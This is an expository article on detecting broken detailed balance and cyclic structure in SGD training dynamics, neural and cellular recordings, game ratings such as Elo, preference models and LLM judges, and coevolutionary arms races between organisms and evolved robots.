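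With B = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and D = diag(1, 2), the drift is the ordinary gradient of −(x² + xy + y²), but the second variable receives twice as much noise as the first. The product BD = [[2, 2], [1, 4]] is not symmetric, so there must be a current. Solving for S gives variances of 3/4 and 5/4 and a covariance of −1/2. The off-diagonal entries of Q are ±1/4, and the entropy production is 1/8 nat per unit of time.

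This weak current carries probability counterclockwise around the origin about once every 21 units of time. Even the slowest-decaying disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in one unit, so a plot of the record would show no obvious rotation.

If we change B to [[2, 1], [2, 2]] and keep the same noise, the second variable responds to the first twice as strongly as the first responds to the second, so the drift is not an ordinary gradient. But BD = [[2, 2], [2, 4]] is symmetric, so there is no current. Without knowing D, we could not tell from the presence or absence of a current whether the drift has a potential in the ordinary metric.

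### From a record to a test

The first step is to choose the variables, often the leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The next is to discard the early part of the record and check that the rest is steady. For training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) gives a convenient check. Without momentum, the average of θ·g should equal η/2 times the average of |g|², where θ is the weights, g the batch gradient and η the learning rate. If the two differ, the average of |θ|² is still changing.

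**Counting or measuring area.** One way to estimate the current is to divide the space into cells and count transitions between them. *Coarse-graining nonequilibrium diffusions with Markov chains* (2025) confirms on two solvable processes that a discrete approximation of this kind converges to the correct entropy production. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A cheaper method is to add up the signed area that the trajectory sweeps out around its average position,

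½ Σ (x₁Δx₂ − x₂Δx₁),

and divide by the elapsed time. Under detailed balance, the expected area is zero for every pair of variables. Strang (2024), in *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics*, recommends area over the number of turns around the origin, because the angle becomes unreliable whenever the trajectory passes close to the origin. He also combines the areas for all pairs into one weighted total that estimates the entropy production of a linear process. This avoids a separate test for each pair.

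In the uneven-noise example, the expected area is 1/4 per unit of time, and the random error after T units is about √T. After 16 units, both are 4, but after 400 units, the expected area is 100 and the error is 20.

**Comparing with surrogate data.** A nonzero area does not by itself rule out detailed balance, because a process in detailed balance also sweeps out area by chance. Shuffling the time points removes any current, but it also removes the slow variation that makes chance areas large. A stricter test is to cut the record into blocks much longer than the time over which fluctuations persist, then reverse randomly chosen blocks. Under detailed balance, this leaves the statistics almost unchanged, so the original area should fall within the range of areas from the altered records.

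We can also fit two models to part of the record and compare their predictions on the rest. The restricted model has a drift −DKx, where K is symmetric, and the unrestricted model allows a linear drift with any matrix B. Both use the same D. The two drifts differ by at least the velocity of the current, which gives the unrestricted model an average advantage in log-likelihood of one quarter of the entropy production. In the example this is 1/32 nat per unit of time, so an advantage of 10 nats would take about 320 units of held-out data. For nonlinear processes, the gradient of a flexible function replaces Kx, and the average advantage is still one quarter of the entropy production.

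The whole procedure should first be tested on a process whose entropy production is known, such as the inward spiral with equal noise in both variables. Its entropy production is 2b²/a, whatever the strength of the noise. With a = 1 and b = 2, this is 8, or 64 times that of the uneven-noise example. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) runs this check and recovers the formula from the predictions of a small trained attention model.

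### Currents in stochastic gradient descent

In SGD, the average update is exactly the gradient of the loss. Near a minimum, B is the Hessian H, the symmetric matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and D is proportional to the covariance of the batch gradients. By the condition above, the weights have no current if HD is symmetric. This requires the loss and the noise to have the same principal axes, but the noise can be stronger along some axes than others.

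In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) claimed that, in the long run, the weights concentrate where a potential Φ is low and the most likely trajectories are closed loops. They also claimed that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in every direction. They measured the noise in small image-classification networks and found that the rank of its covariance was only 0.3–2% of the number of weights, so the noise was far from uniform across directions.

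Uneven noise changes the potential but does not always create a current, contrary to what Chaudhari and Soatto suggest. Let the loss be (x² + 2y²)/2 and D = diag(1, 2). The extra noise in y cancels the extra curvature, so in the long run the weights spread equally in both directions, and Φ is (x² + y²)/2 rather than the loss. There is no current because HD is symmetric.

To look for loops, researchers trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), saving the weights after each one. The changes in the weights had more low-frequency variation than Brownian motion would produce, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals. Neither result demonstrates a current, because each came from the frequency spectrum or autocorrelation of individual weights, which is the same when the record runs backward. The gradient also shrank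 by about a factor of three during the run, so slow drift may explain some of the low-frequency variation.

The theoretical argument for closed loops is also incomplete. It relies on the rotating part of the motion preserving volume, but volume-preserving motion need not return exactly to its start, as in larger zero-sum games. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) make a related objection in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. They expect paths that gradually fill a surface instead of closing, because the oscillations in a large network have many unrelated frequencies.

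Kunin and colleagues resumed training a ResNet-18 image classifier that had already converged on ImageNet. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed. As in the example with D = diag(1, 2), they spread by similar amounts in two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. Kunin and colleagues explain this by assuming that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. But under that assumption HD is symmetric, so the weights would have no current without momentum.

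The currents they report are between each weight direction and its own velocity. When they plotted velocity against position, the trajectory turned clockwise, as their theory of training with momentum predicts. But any steady record of a smoothly moving quantity turns clockwise on such a plot, because position rises whenever velocity is positive, so the direction of rotation is not informative. The speed of rotation is better evidence, because it differed between the two weight directions and the theory ties it to the curvature of the loss.

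Whether this counts as broken detailed balance depends on whether time reversal also reverses the velocities, as it does in mechanics. If we reverse them, the model of Kunin and colleagues obeys detailed balance when the loss and noise share principal axes. The observed oscillations are therefore consistent with inertia in a single potential, like those of a pendulum in air.

In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, Itin (2026) proves that, in a linear approximation with Gaussian noise, SGD is reversible exactly when suitably transformed curvature and noise matrices commute. For real networks, he measures how the curvature changes between two consecutive states, weighted by the step between them. This quantity changes sign when the states swap places, so a nonzero average means that the trajectories differ statistically when run backward. He found this asymmetry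 in convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR image datasets. He did not assume that the networks had reached a steady state, so the asymmetry need not come from a steady current.

Step size and batch size both matter when testing for a hidden potential. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that four measures of irreversibility, including a form of entropy production, agree to leading order in the step size. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) studies SGD with added noise that is equal in all directions. The entropy production became negligible as the batches grew, which suggests that the uneven noise from small batches caused the current.

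The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes persistent currents as a possible feature of SGD after the loss has stabilized, and notes that most rigorous treatments still rely on a continuous-time approximation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work by Chaudhari and Soatto, and by Kunin and colleagues, on circular currents around critical points. The theory establishes that such currents can occur, but finding one in a training record would not show that the network lacked an objective, because noise can produce a current even when every average update follows the gradient of one loss.

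### Cells and brains

Biologists use the same tests to check whether a fluctuating system consumes energy to drive its motion. In 2016, Battle and colleagues introduced the method of counting net transitions between regions of a space of shapes. They found circulation in the beating of a flagellum, the whip-like filament that propels some cells. They also found it in the motion of cilia, which are similar filaments, and this was less predictable because those cilia have no regular beat.

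In *Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism*, Wan and Goldstein (2018) applied a similar analysis to an alga with eight flagella. The alga switches between swimming forward, stopping, and brief "shocks" in which the beat reverses. The switches formed cycles with a preferred direction, and they used the entropy production of the switching to measure how strongly it violated detailed balance.

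In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020) analyzed brain scans of 590 healthy adults at rest and during seven tasks. The scans recorded blood oxygen in 100 regions every 0.72 seconds. To compare equal amounts of data, they used 176 measurements, or about two minutes, from each person in each setting. They grouped the measurements into eight states, the largest number for which every possible transition occurred at least once in each setting.

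Entropy production was above chance level in every setting (p < 0.001). It was lowest at rest and 20 times higher in a task that involved moving parts of the body. Across the eight settings, each additional physical response was associated with an increase of 0.07 ± 0.03 bits. In a memory task, the harder version produced about twice as much entropy as the easier one, although both required responses equally often.

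Lynn and colleagues also checked that shuffling the measurements removed the currents and that head movement did not explain the differences. The ranking of the tasks stayed the same when they allowed each state to depend on up to five previous ones. These checks are evidence that the recordings have a real direction of time, but they don't establish its source. The tasks present stimuli in a planned order, so part of the entropy production may reflect that order rather than a cycle that the brain sustains by itself.

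### What hides a current and what imitates one

Recording too few variables can hide a current completely. If we record only x from the noisy inward spiral, we see it oscillate but can't detect the current, because any stationary Gaussian record of one variable has the same statistics forward and backward in time. A record with only two discrete states also always gives zero net current, because the system must return to the first state before it can move to the second again.

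Merging states can lower the true entropy production but never raise it. In the one-way cycle 1→2→3→1, merging states 2 and 3 leaves two states with no net current between them. Positive entropy production in the merged states therefore still shows that the full process breaks detailed balance, but a zero result does not rule this out. Using more states makes estimation harder, since k states have k² transition probabilities to estimate and chance differences between them raise the apparent entropy production.

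A test can miss a violation of detailed balance if the observations span too little time. *Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* reports that muscle stem cells broke detailed balance in how they moved as they activated, while two other cell types did not. The violation disappeared when the researchers used heavily overlapping time windows, the first and last of which were only 13 minutes apart. They thought cells were unlikely to change state in that time.

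**A moving target.** A changing environment can produce loops even if the process always descends a function. Suppose x and y follow the same signal, cos t, with x adjusting at rate 1 and y at rate 1/2:

dx/dt = −(x − cos t)

dy/dt = −½(y − cos t)

At each moment, this is gradient descent on (x − cos t)²/2 + (y − cos t)²/4. But y lags further behind the signal than x, so (x, y) traces a loop of area 0.1π every 2π units of time. Two sensors that report the same quantity with different delays can also create a loop. Recording the signal, or repeating the experiment with it held constant, distinguishes these cases from a current that the process itself maintains.

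Measuring the asymmetry of a network's connections is not a reliable substitute for measuring its motion. In simulations of 100 two-state units with random asymmetric couplings, Lynn and colleagues found clear loops when noise was low but only weak currents when it was high. In the attention model of *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models*, asymmetry between queries and keys rose together with entropy production during training. But *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) found no clear relationship between asymmetry and entropy production in recurrent networks built to produce currents of different strengths.

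## Separating skill from cycles in contests and preferences

We can ask whether one number per player accounts for who beats whom in a contest. We can ask the same about preferences, where the options are the players and a person or program picks the winner of each pair.

### One rating per player

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that player i beats player j. The log-odds of winning are

fᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ),

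which is 0 for an even match, 1 for a 73% chance of winning and 2 for an 88% chance. Swapping the players changes the sign, so the table of log-odds is antisymmetric. Ratings explain the table completely if fᵢⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ for every pair. Elo ratings, which chess federations use, rest on this assumption, as does the Bradley–Terry model in statistics.

In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove that such ratings exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of players. If every pair has played, checking loops of three is enough.

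When no ratings fit exactly, the closest ones come from the same least-squares split that separates the potential and harmonic parts of a finite game. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) developed this method for rankings, where it is known as HodgeRank. With complete, equally weighted data, each player's best-fitting rating is the mean of that player's row, including the zero on the diagonal, and the residuals are purely cyclic.

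Suppose A leads B by 1.0 in log-odds, B leads C by 1.0, and A leads C by 0.5:

| | A | B | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The ratings predict leads of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The residuals are therefore 0.5 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. Their squares sum to 0.75, while the squares of the original leads sum to 2.25, so one third of the squared total is cyclic.

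Yet these players have a clear order, because A usually beats B and C, and B usually beats C. The cyclic part appears because A's lead over C is less than 2.0, the sum of the other two leads. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, stress the difference between a transitive game, in which the winners form a consistent order, and an additive one, in which the log-odds also add up. With three players, a cyclic share of one third or less rules out a cycle of winners, and a share above two thirds guarantees one. Between these values, either is possible.

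A rating can even reverse the order of two players in a transitive game. Suppose A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A wins 60% of games on average and B wins 65%, so B gets the higher Elo rating even though A usually beats B.

### Missing games, uneven schedules and chance

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if the log-odds are not additive, the long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. In the three-player example, the ranking is A, B, C if A and C never meet, A, C, B if B and C never meet, and B, A, C if A and B never meet. Each time, the ratings fit the remaining results perfectly, so the residual is zero and does not show that the log-odds are not additive. A nonzero residual is possible only if the pairs that have played form a loop.

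When some pairings are missing, checking loops of three is no longer enough to rule out cycles. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every available loop of three is consistent but the loop through all six is not. Filling the gaps with random results doesn't help because it exaggerates the cyclic part, as Strang and colleagues show.

Unequal numbers of games also change the ratings. HodgeRank can weight each pair by its number of games, which makes the ratings fit frequent pairings more closely. In the three-player example, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.5, and the fit spreads this misfit over the three pairs. If A and C play each other ten times as often as the other pairs do, the misfit for A and C falls from 0.5 to 0.07. A's predicted lead over B also falls, from 0.5 to 0.29, although A's results against B have not changed.

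Adding near-identical players has a similar effect. In rock-paper-scissors with log-odds of 1 for each win, all three ratings are zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25. To prevent this, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their probabilities in an equilibrium of a game where each side chooses a player. The two copies of scissors then share the weight that a single copy would have.

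Chance produces cycles too. If three equally strong players each play one another once, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) gives an example of a five-player tournament in which all players start with equal ratings and three of them form a rock-paper-scissors triangle. That isn't surprising, since coin flips would produce 2.5 such triangles on average.

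More games reduce the problem slowly. In the three-player example, the standard error of the estimated sum around the loop is about 1.2 after ten games per pair, nearly as large as the true value of 1.5, and falls to 0.38 after 100 games per pair. For larger tables, we can simulate results from the fitted ratings, with as many games for each pair as in the real data, and count how often chance alone produces a cyclic share as large as the observed one.

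### Cycles in Go, chess and StarCraft

Elo ratings can fail badly among a few strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. They fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo, and the ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

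Their extension of Elo, mElo, gives each player two more numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and predicts log-odds of

rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

The new terms can represent a cycle. If three players have the same rating and their points (a, b) are evenly spaced around a circle, each player beats the next. For the three Go programs, mElo predicted the right favorite every time.

Adding parameters improves a model's fit to almost any table, so a better test is how well the model predicts results left out of the fitting. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in tables from many games and predicted them with a related model that uses only the terms aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. It generally did better than Elo, especially in games with strong cycles, but on random tables, models with more parameters only fitted more of the noise.

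They also studied games between people. Among strong chess players on the website Lichess, the fitted model was fully transitive only when they limited the data to pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the results looked less transitive than in chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

Cycles seem to be most common among players of middling skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) sorted strategies from nine games into layers by strength and found that the layers were narrow at the top and bottom and wide in the middle. They argue that middling players have distinct styles that work well against some opponents and badly against others, while at the highest level the outcome depends mostly on skill.

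They also prove that many games contain enormous cycles. If players can exchange signals through their early moves, a strategy can be designed to win or lose depending on which opponent it faces. In Go, this permits a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People are unlikely to play such strategies, so the proof doesn't show how common cycles are in real contests.

When strategies beat each other in a cycle, a program that learns by playing against its latest version can keep beating that version without becoming stronger overall. Training against a larger set of opponents helps. Suppose the strategies form layers, each of which beats everything below it, and every new strategy has to beat all the current opponents. If those opponents are rock, paper and scissors, no strategy in their layer can beat all three, so the new strategy must come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove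 that this kind of training converges if the set of opponents is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. The middle layers of a game like Go are far too large for this, so the theorem shows why variety helps but doesn't give a practical number of opponents.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained against a league of opponents. According to Bertrand and colleagues, its developers found that ordinary self-play "is more forgetful" in this game and tried to avoid cycles by having it play all earlier members of the league. The league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in other members. In Bertrand and colleagues' analysis, results among AlphaStar agents were mainly transitive. But agents from early and late in training differ greatly in strength, which can hide cycles among agents at the same stage.

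### When a majority has no ranking

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three voters rank three responses to a question:

- The first voter prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function gives each response a single number, so it can't reproduce these majorities, which would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Every row of the log-odds table has a mean of zero, so the whole table is cyclic.

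This affects language models because developers often train them with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If each pair were compared equally often, a reward model fitted to these three voters' choices would give A, B and C the same reward. It would then predict an even split for each pair, although the voters actually split two to one.

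In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with a model of the probability that people prefer one response to another. This probability becomes the payoff in a game between two language models. The aim is an equilibrium, a way of choosing responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three voters, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C with equal probability. Simple gradient steps can circle in such a game, so the method regularizes toward a reference.

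The two approaches can differ even without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, a reward model ranks B first, as Elo would. The equilibrium is to always choose A, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. If we remove C from the data, the reward model also ranks A first, while the equilibrium doesn't change.

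There is still a good case for a single reward. The equilibrium doesn't settle the disagreement among the three voters, since whichever response it picks, two of them prefer another one. Choosing A over B in the second example ignores B's higher average support. A reward model also needs fewer evaluations, since comparing 100 responses takes 100 scores, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 judgments.

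The benefit of modelling cycles may also be small in practice. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that adding a cyclic part to a reward model raises its accuracy in predicting preferences from 73.53% to 74.51%. A general preference model without a separate reward did no better than the ordinary reward model.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, and the models' judgments can also form cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions used to compare language models. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three models' responses, its preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three were of similar quality. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared. Coin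 flips would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments may have reflected little preference.

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, averaged over all instructions, showed no cycles among 20 models. But the win rates were not additive, so the ranking depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings raised the ranking's Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%.

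Whether a cycle matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) notes that a cycle among weak responses does not prevent one response from beating all the others. On 100 prompts, its judge's preferences were often cyclic when there were many responses to compare. Cycles were less common, but still occurred, when the judge assessed each checklist item separately. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency scores often matter least for recovering the ranking.

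A lack of cycles also doesn't mean that a judge is reliable. A judge that picks a new random order for each run has no cycles within a run, but its rankings are useless. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both cycles within a run and agreement between runs. They asked three models to prioritize people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings agreed most from run to run.

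Their measure of cycles is the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest possible number. A judge that flips coins scores 0.5 on average for five items but only about 0.03 for 100, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The most detailed recent test rejects the hypothesis that language models' preferences follow a single scale with simple noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, varying the wording and the order of the options. They tested whether, when a model prefers A to B and B to C, its preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two. Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test by more than sampling noise could explain.

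Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but their test does not establish that. The three-player example also fails the test, because A beats B 73% of the time but C only 62%, even though the order A, B, C is consistent with every result. Failing the test rules out a single scale with the same kind of independent noise for every item. Some of the models' choices did form cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

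A mixture of up to five consistent orderings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. A model that works this way would resemble the three voters, with its ranking changing from one answer to the next. But a mixture doesn't have to reflect different values, because several models also needed a mixture to fit their comparisons of American cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Population is a matter of fact, so these orderings reflect confusion about Denver's size.

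## Whether coevolutionary arms races make progress

Unlike the fixed players in a contest table, two coevolving populations adapt to each other, so a rising win rate may mean that one side has improved or that the other has become worse. Biologists found a version of this problem in the fossil record, and it also arises whenever programs learn by competing.

### Constant extinction and the Red Queen

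In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", a study of how long groups of organisms last before they die out. The data covered 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the number of groups that reached each age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains that such a plot is a straight line if the chance of extinction is the same at every age. Most of Van Valen's lines were nearly straight. If 10% of genera die out every million years, for example, half disappear within 6.6 million years, and each survivor has an even chance of lasting another 6.6 million, regardless of its age.

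Van Valen later restated the claim with its limits in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*. The claim applies to groups whose members have similar ecology, and the probability of extinction differs between these groups.

Constant risk is surprising if natural selection keeps making species better adapted. Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are evolving too. An improvement in one is a setback for others, so all must keep changing and none becomes safer. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in place. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) points out that Van Valen thought of fitness in terms of extinction, and that the hypothesis changed when population geneticists adopted it.

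Extinction rates are a poor test of whether species improve. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) report that older genera of marine fossils are more likely to survive extinction events than younger ones. Their model reproduces this pattern even though no lineage in it changes. For example, if half of all genera have a 20% chance of dying out per million years and the other half have a 5% chance, the average risk starts at 12.5% and falls to about 7% after 10 million years, because by then 85% of the survivors are from the lower-risk half.

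Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, adds that higher extinction among young species may not be a general pattern, and would be consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis even if it were. A constant extinction rate isn't conclusive either, since it could also occur if species never improved.

### What a flat win rate can mean

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described an arms race as a runaway series of adaptations and counter-adaptations, for example between predators and prey. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection on rabbits is stronger and they may evolve faster than foxes.

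Escalation is only one possible result of a coevolutionary arms race. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may get stuck at local optima, or they may cycle forever.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes a simple cycle that works like matching pennies. Predators alternate between two hunting strategies and prey between two ways of escaping, and every switch benefits the side that makes it.

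A steady win rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the log-odds that a predator catches its prey equal the predator's skill minus the prey's. If both skills rise from 0 to 3, predators still catch half of the prey they meet, just as they would if neither skill had changed. But the improved predators would catch 95% of the original prey. In the four-strategy cycle, the win rate fluctuates, but its average over each full cycle stays the same.

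Miconi (2009) therefore distinguished three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against earlier opponents, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Every switch in the four-strategy cycle is local progress, but after four switches both populations are back where they started.

### Opponents from other times

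A time-shift experiment tests a population against opponents from its own past, present and future. The experimenter needs a stock of old opponents, such as frozen bacteria, dormant eggs or saved programs.

In an escalating arms race, opponents from further back in time are easier to beat. In a cycle, success instead rises and falls with the opponent's distance in time. Suppose the prey's traits move around a circle at a steady speed and the predators' traits follow a quarter-turn behind. Let the log-odds of a catch be 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the predators' traits and the prey's. The table compares the predators' success in this cycle with their success in an arms race where the log-odds change by 1 in the time a quarter-turn takes.

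| Prey from | Escalation | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter-turn ahead | 27% | 12% |
| the present | 50% | 50% |
| a quarter-turn ago | 73% | 88% |
| a half-turn ago | 88% | 50% |
| three quarter-turns ago | 95% | 12% |

Over short time shifts, escalation and cycling look alike, because in both cases prey from the recent past are easier to catch than current prey, and future prey are harder. Only shifts longer than a quarter of a cycle distinguish them. If cycling predators tracked the prey with almost no lag, they would do best against their contemporaries and worse against past or future prey.

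### Hosts and parasites

The water flea *Daphnia magna* and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* both leave dormant stages in pond mud. In 2007, Decaestecker and colleagues hatched *Daphnia* eggs from dated layers of sediment and exposed the animals to parasites from the same layer and from the layers just below and above it. Parasites from the same layer were more infective than earlier or later ones, as we would expect if the parasite closely follows a changing host.

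Virulence, the harm a parasite does to an infected host, rose steadily over the same record while another trait fluctuated. Whether the parasite made progress therefore depends on which trait we measure.

*Environmental variation causes different (co) evolutionary routes to the same adaptive destination* describes a time-shift test over a single epidemic. The researchers stocked 20 outdoor ponds with the same *Daphnia* genotypes and the same mix of parasites, and stirred the water in half of the ponds. They compared how well the original parasites and those from the end of the epidemic infected a test set of hosts. The parasites had become better at infecting the host genotypes in the ponds but worse at infecting genotypes from elsewhere.

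An arms race between bacteria and viruses can escalate. In 2002, Buckling and Rainey grew cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* together with one of its viruses for hundreds of bacterial generations. The bacteria came to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses came to infect a wider range of bacteria. The cultures started from identical strains but diverged. Bacteria ended up more resistant to the viruses from their own culture than to those from others, so part of their progress was specific to the viruses they had met.

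In 2011, Hall and colleagues reported that the arms race between the same bacterium and virus slowed over time, which they attributed to broad resistance and broad infectivity increasingly reducing fitness in other ways. Fluctuating selection continued and became more important, so a shorter experiment would have recorded mainly the escalation.

Genetics helps explain why *Daphnia* and its parasite fluctuate instead. According to *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*, a *Daphnia* clone is either completely susceptible or completely resistant to a given strain of the parasite. This fits a matching-allele model, in which a parasite can infect only hosts with the corresponding gene variants, so no host variant is better than the others against every parasite. *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing* describes the cycle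 this should produce. Parasites thrive when the host variants they match are common, and selection then favors hosts with rare variants. After a delay, the parasites adapt to those variants too.

*A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* followed a wild population through the epidemics of 2014 and 2015, testing the resistance of 60 to 100 clones every two to three weeks. At the peak of an epidemic, 70–95% of the animals had the parasite, and selection by the parasite explained the changes in resistance. The work on structural polymorphism also found rapid evolution during an epidemic, in a large section of DNA whose structure varies between individuals. Rapid change in one direction shows that selection is strong, but to demonstrate a cycle, researchers would have to see the same variants become rare and then common again.

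### Tournaments across generations

Researchers can save every generation in a computer experiment. Cliff and Miller (1995) tested each generation's best individual, its champion, against the opposing champions of all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano (1998) added opponents from later generations, which produces a square grid of results.

Miconi and Channon explain how to read such a grid in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. If every champion beats all earlier opponents, the grid divides along its diagonal into two solid triangles, one for each population's wins. A breakdown in the arms race shows up as a mark of the wrong color, where a champion loses to an opponent that its ancestors could beat. In a steady cycle, each result depends only on how far apart in time the two champions lived, so the grid has stripes parallel to the diagonal.

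A full grid for 500 generations takes 250,000 matches. Miconi and Channon, who evolved simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube, reduced this to 2,500 by sampling only every tenth generation. In one run, most champions of one population after about generation 120 had similar records of wins and losses, so evolution was apparently only fine-tuning one type of creature. The exceptions were champions from about generations 310 and 460, which could beat a group of opponents that no other champion in the sample could, so the population had gained an ability, lost it and then regained it.

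The dominance tournament, introduced by Stanley and Miikkulainen in 2002, needs fewer matches. The first champion starts a list of dominant strategies, and a later champion joins only if it beats everyone already on the list. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) uses this method to distinguish a series of ever stronger strategies from switching between alternatives. In rock-paper-scissors, the list can hold at most two strategies, because the third always loses to one of them.

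The list of dominant strategies can grow even when skill does not improve. If the result between any two strategies were a coin flip, a new champion would beat all k strategies on the list with probability 1/2ᵏ. About 1,000 generations would then produce around ten dominant strategies with no difference in skill. Miconi and Channon also note that an earlier strategy that was never on the list may beat the current dominant one.

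### Predator and prey robots

Tests within one run can establish historical progress, but testing for global progress requires opponents from outside the run. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments with simulated robots, for example, some robots trained against a "hall of fame", an archive of past champions, while others faced only recent opponents. Training with the archive made robots more reliable against their ancestors' opponents, but in some cases these robots lost to robots trained without it.

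Simione and Nolfi suggest that a growing archive can contain many similar opponents, so that robots overfit to them and do badly against others. Facing so many old opponents can also trap the robots early at a local optimum.

Their alternative filters robots after training. They evolved 80 predators and 80 prey, all simulated wheeled robots controlled by neural networks. In each phase, 10 robots from one population trained for 100 generations against 10 opponents chosen to pose different challenges. The original 80 robots and the 10 newly trained ones then competed for 80 places, based on results against all 80 opponents. A robot that had improved against its 10 training opponents by getting worse against the other 70 was likely to be eliminated. The other 70 opponents worked like validation data in machine learning, which researchers hold back from training to detect overfitting.

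After 150,000 generations, the predators scored about 0.25 against current prey and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, on a scale where faster captures score higher. The prey scored 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against old ones. The predators became better hunters, but their score against contemporary prey fell during the run because the prey improved more. When Simione and Nolfi removed the filter and let every robot train against all 80 current opponents, they found no historical progress.

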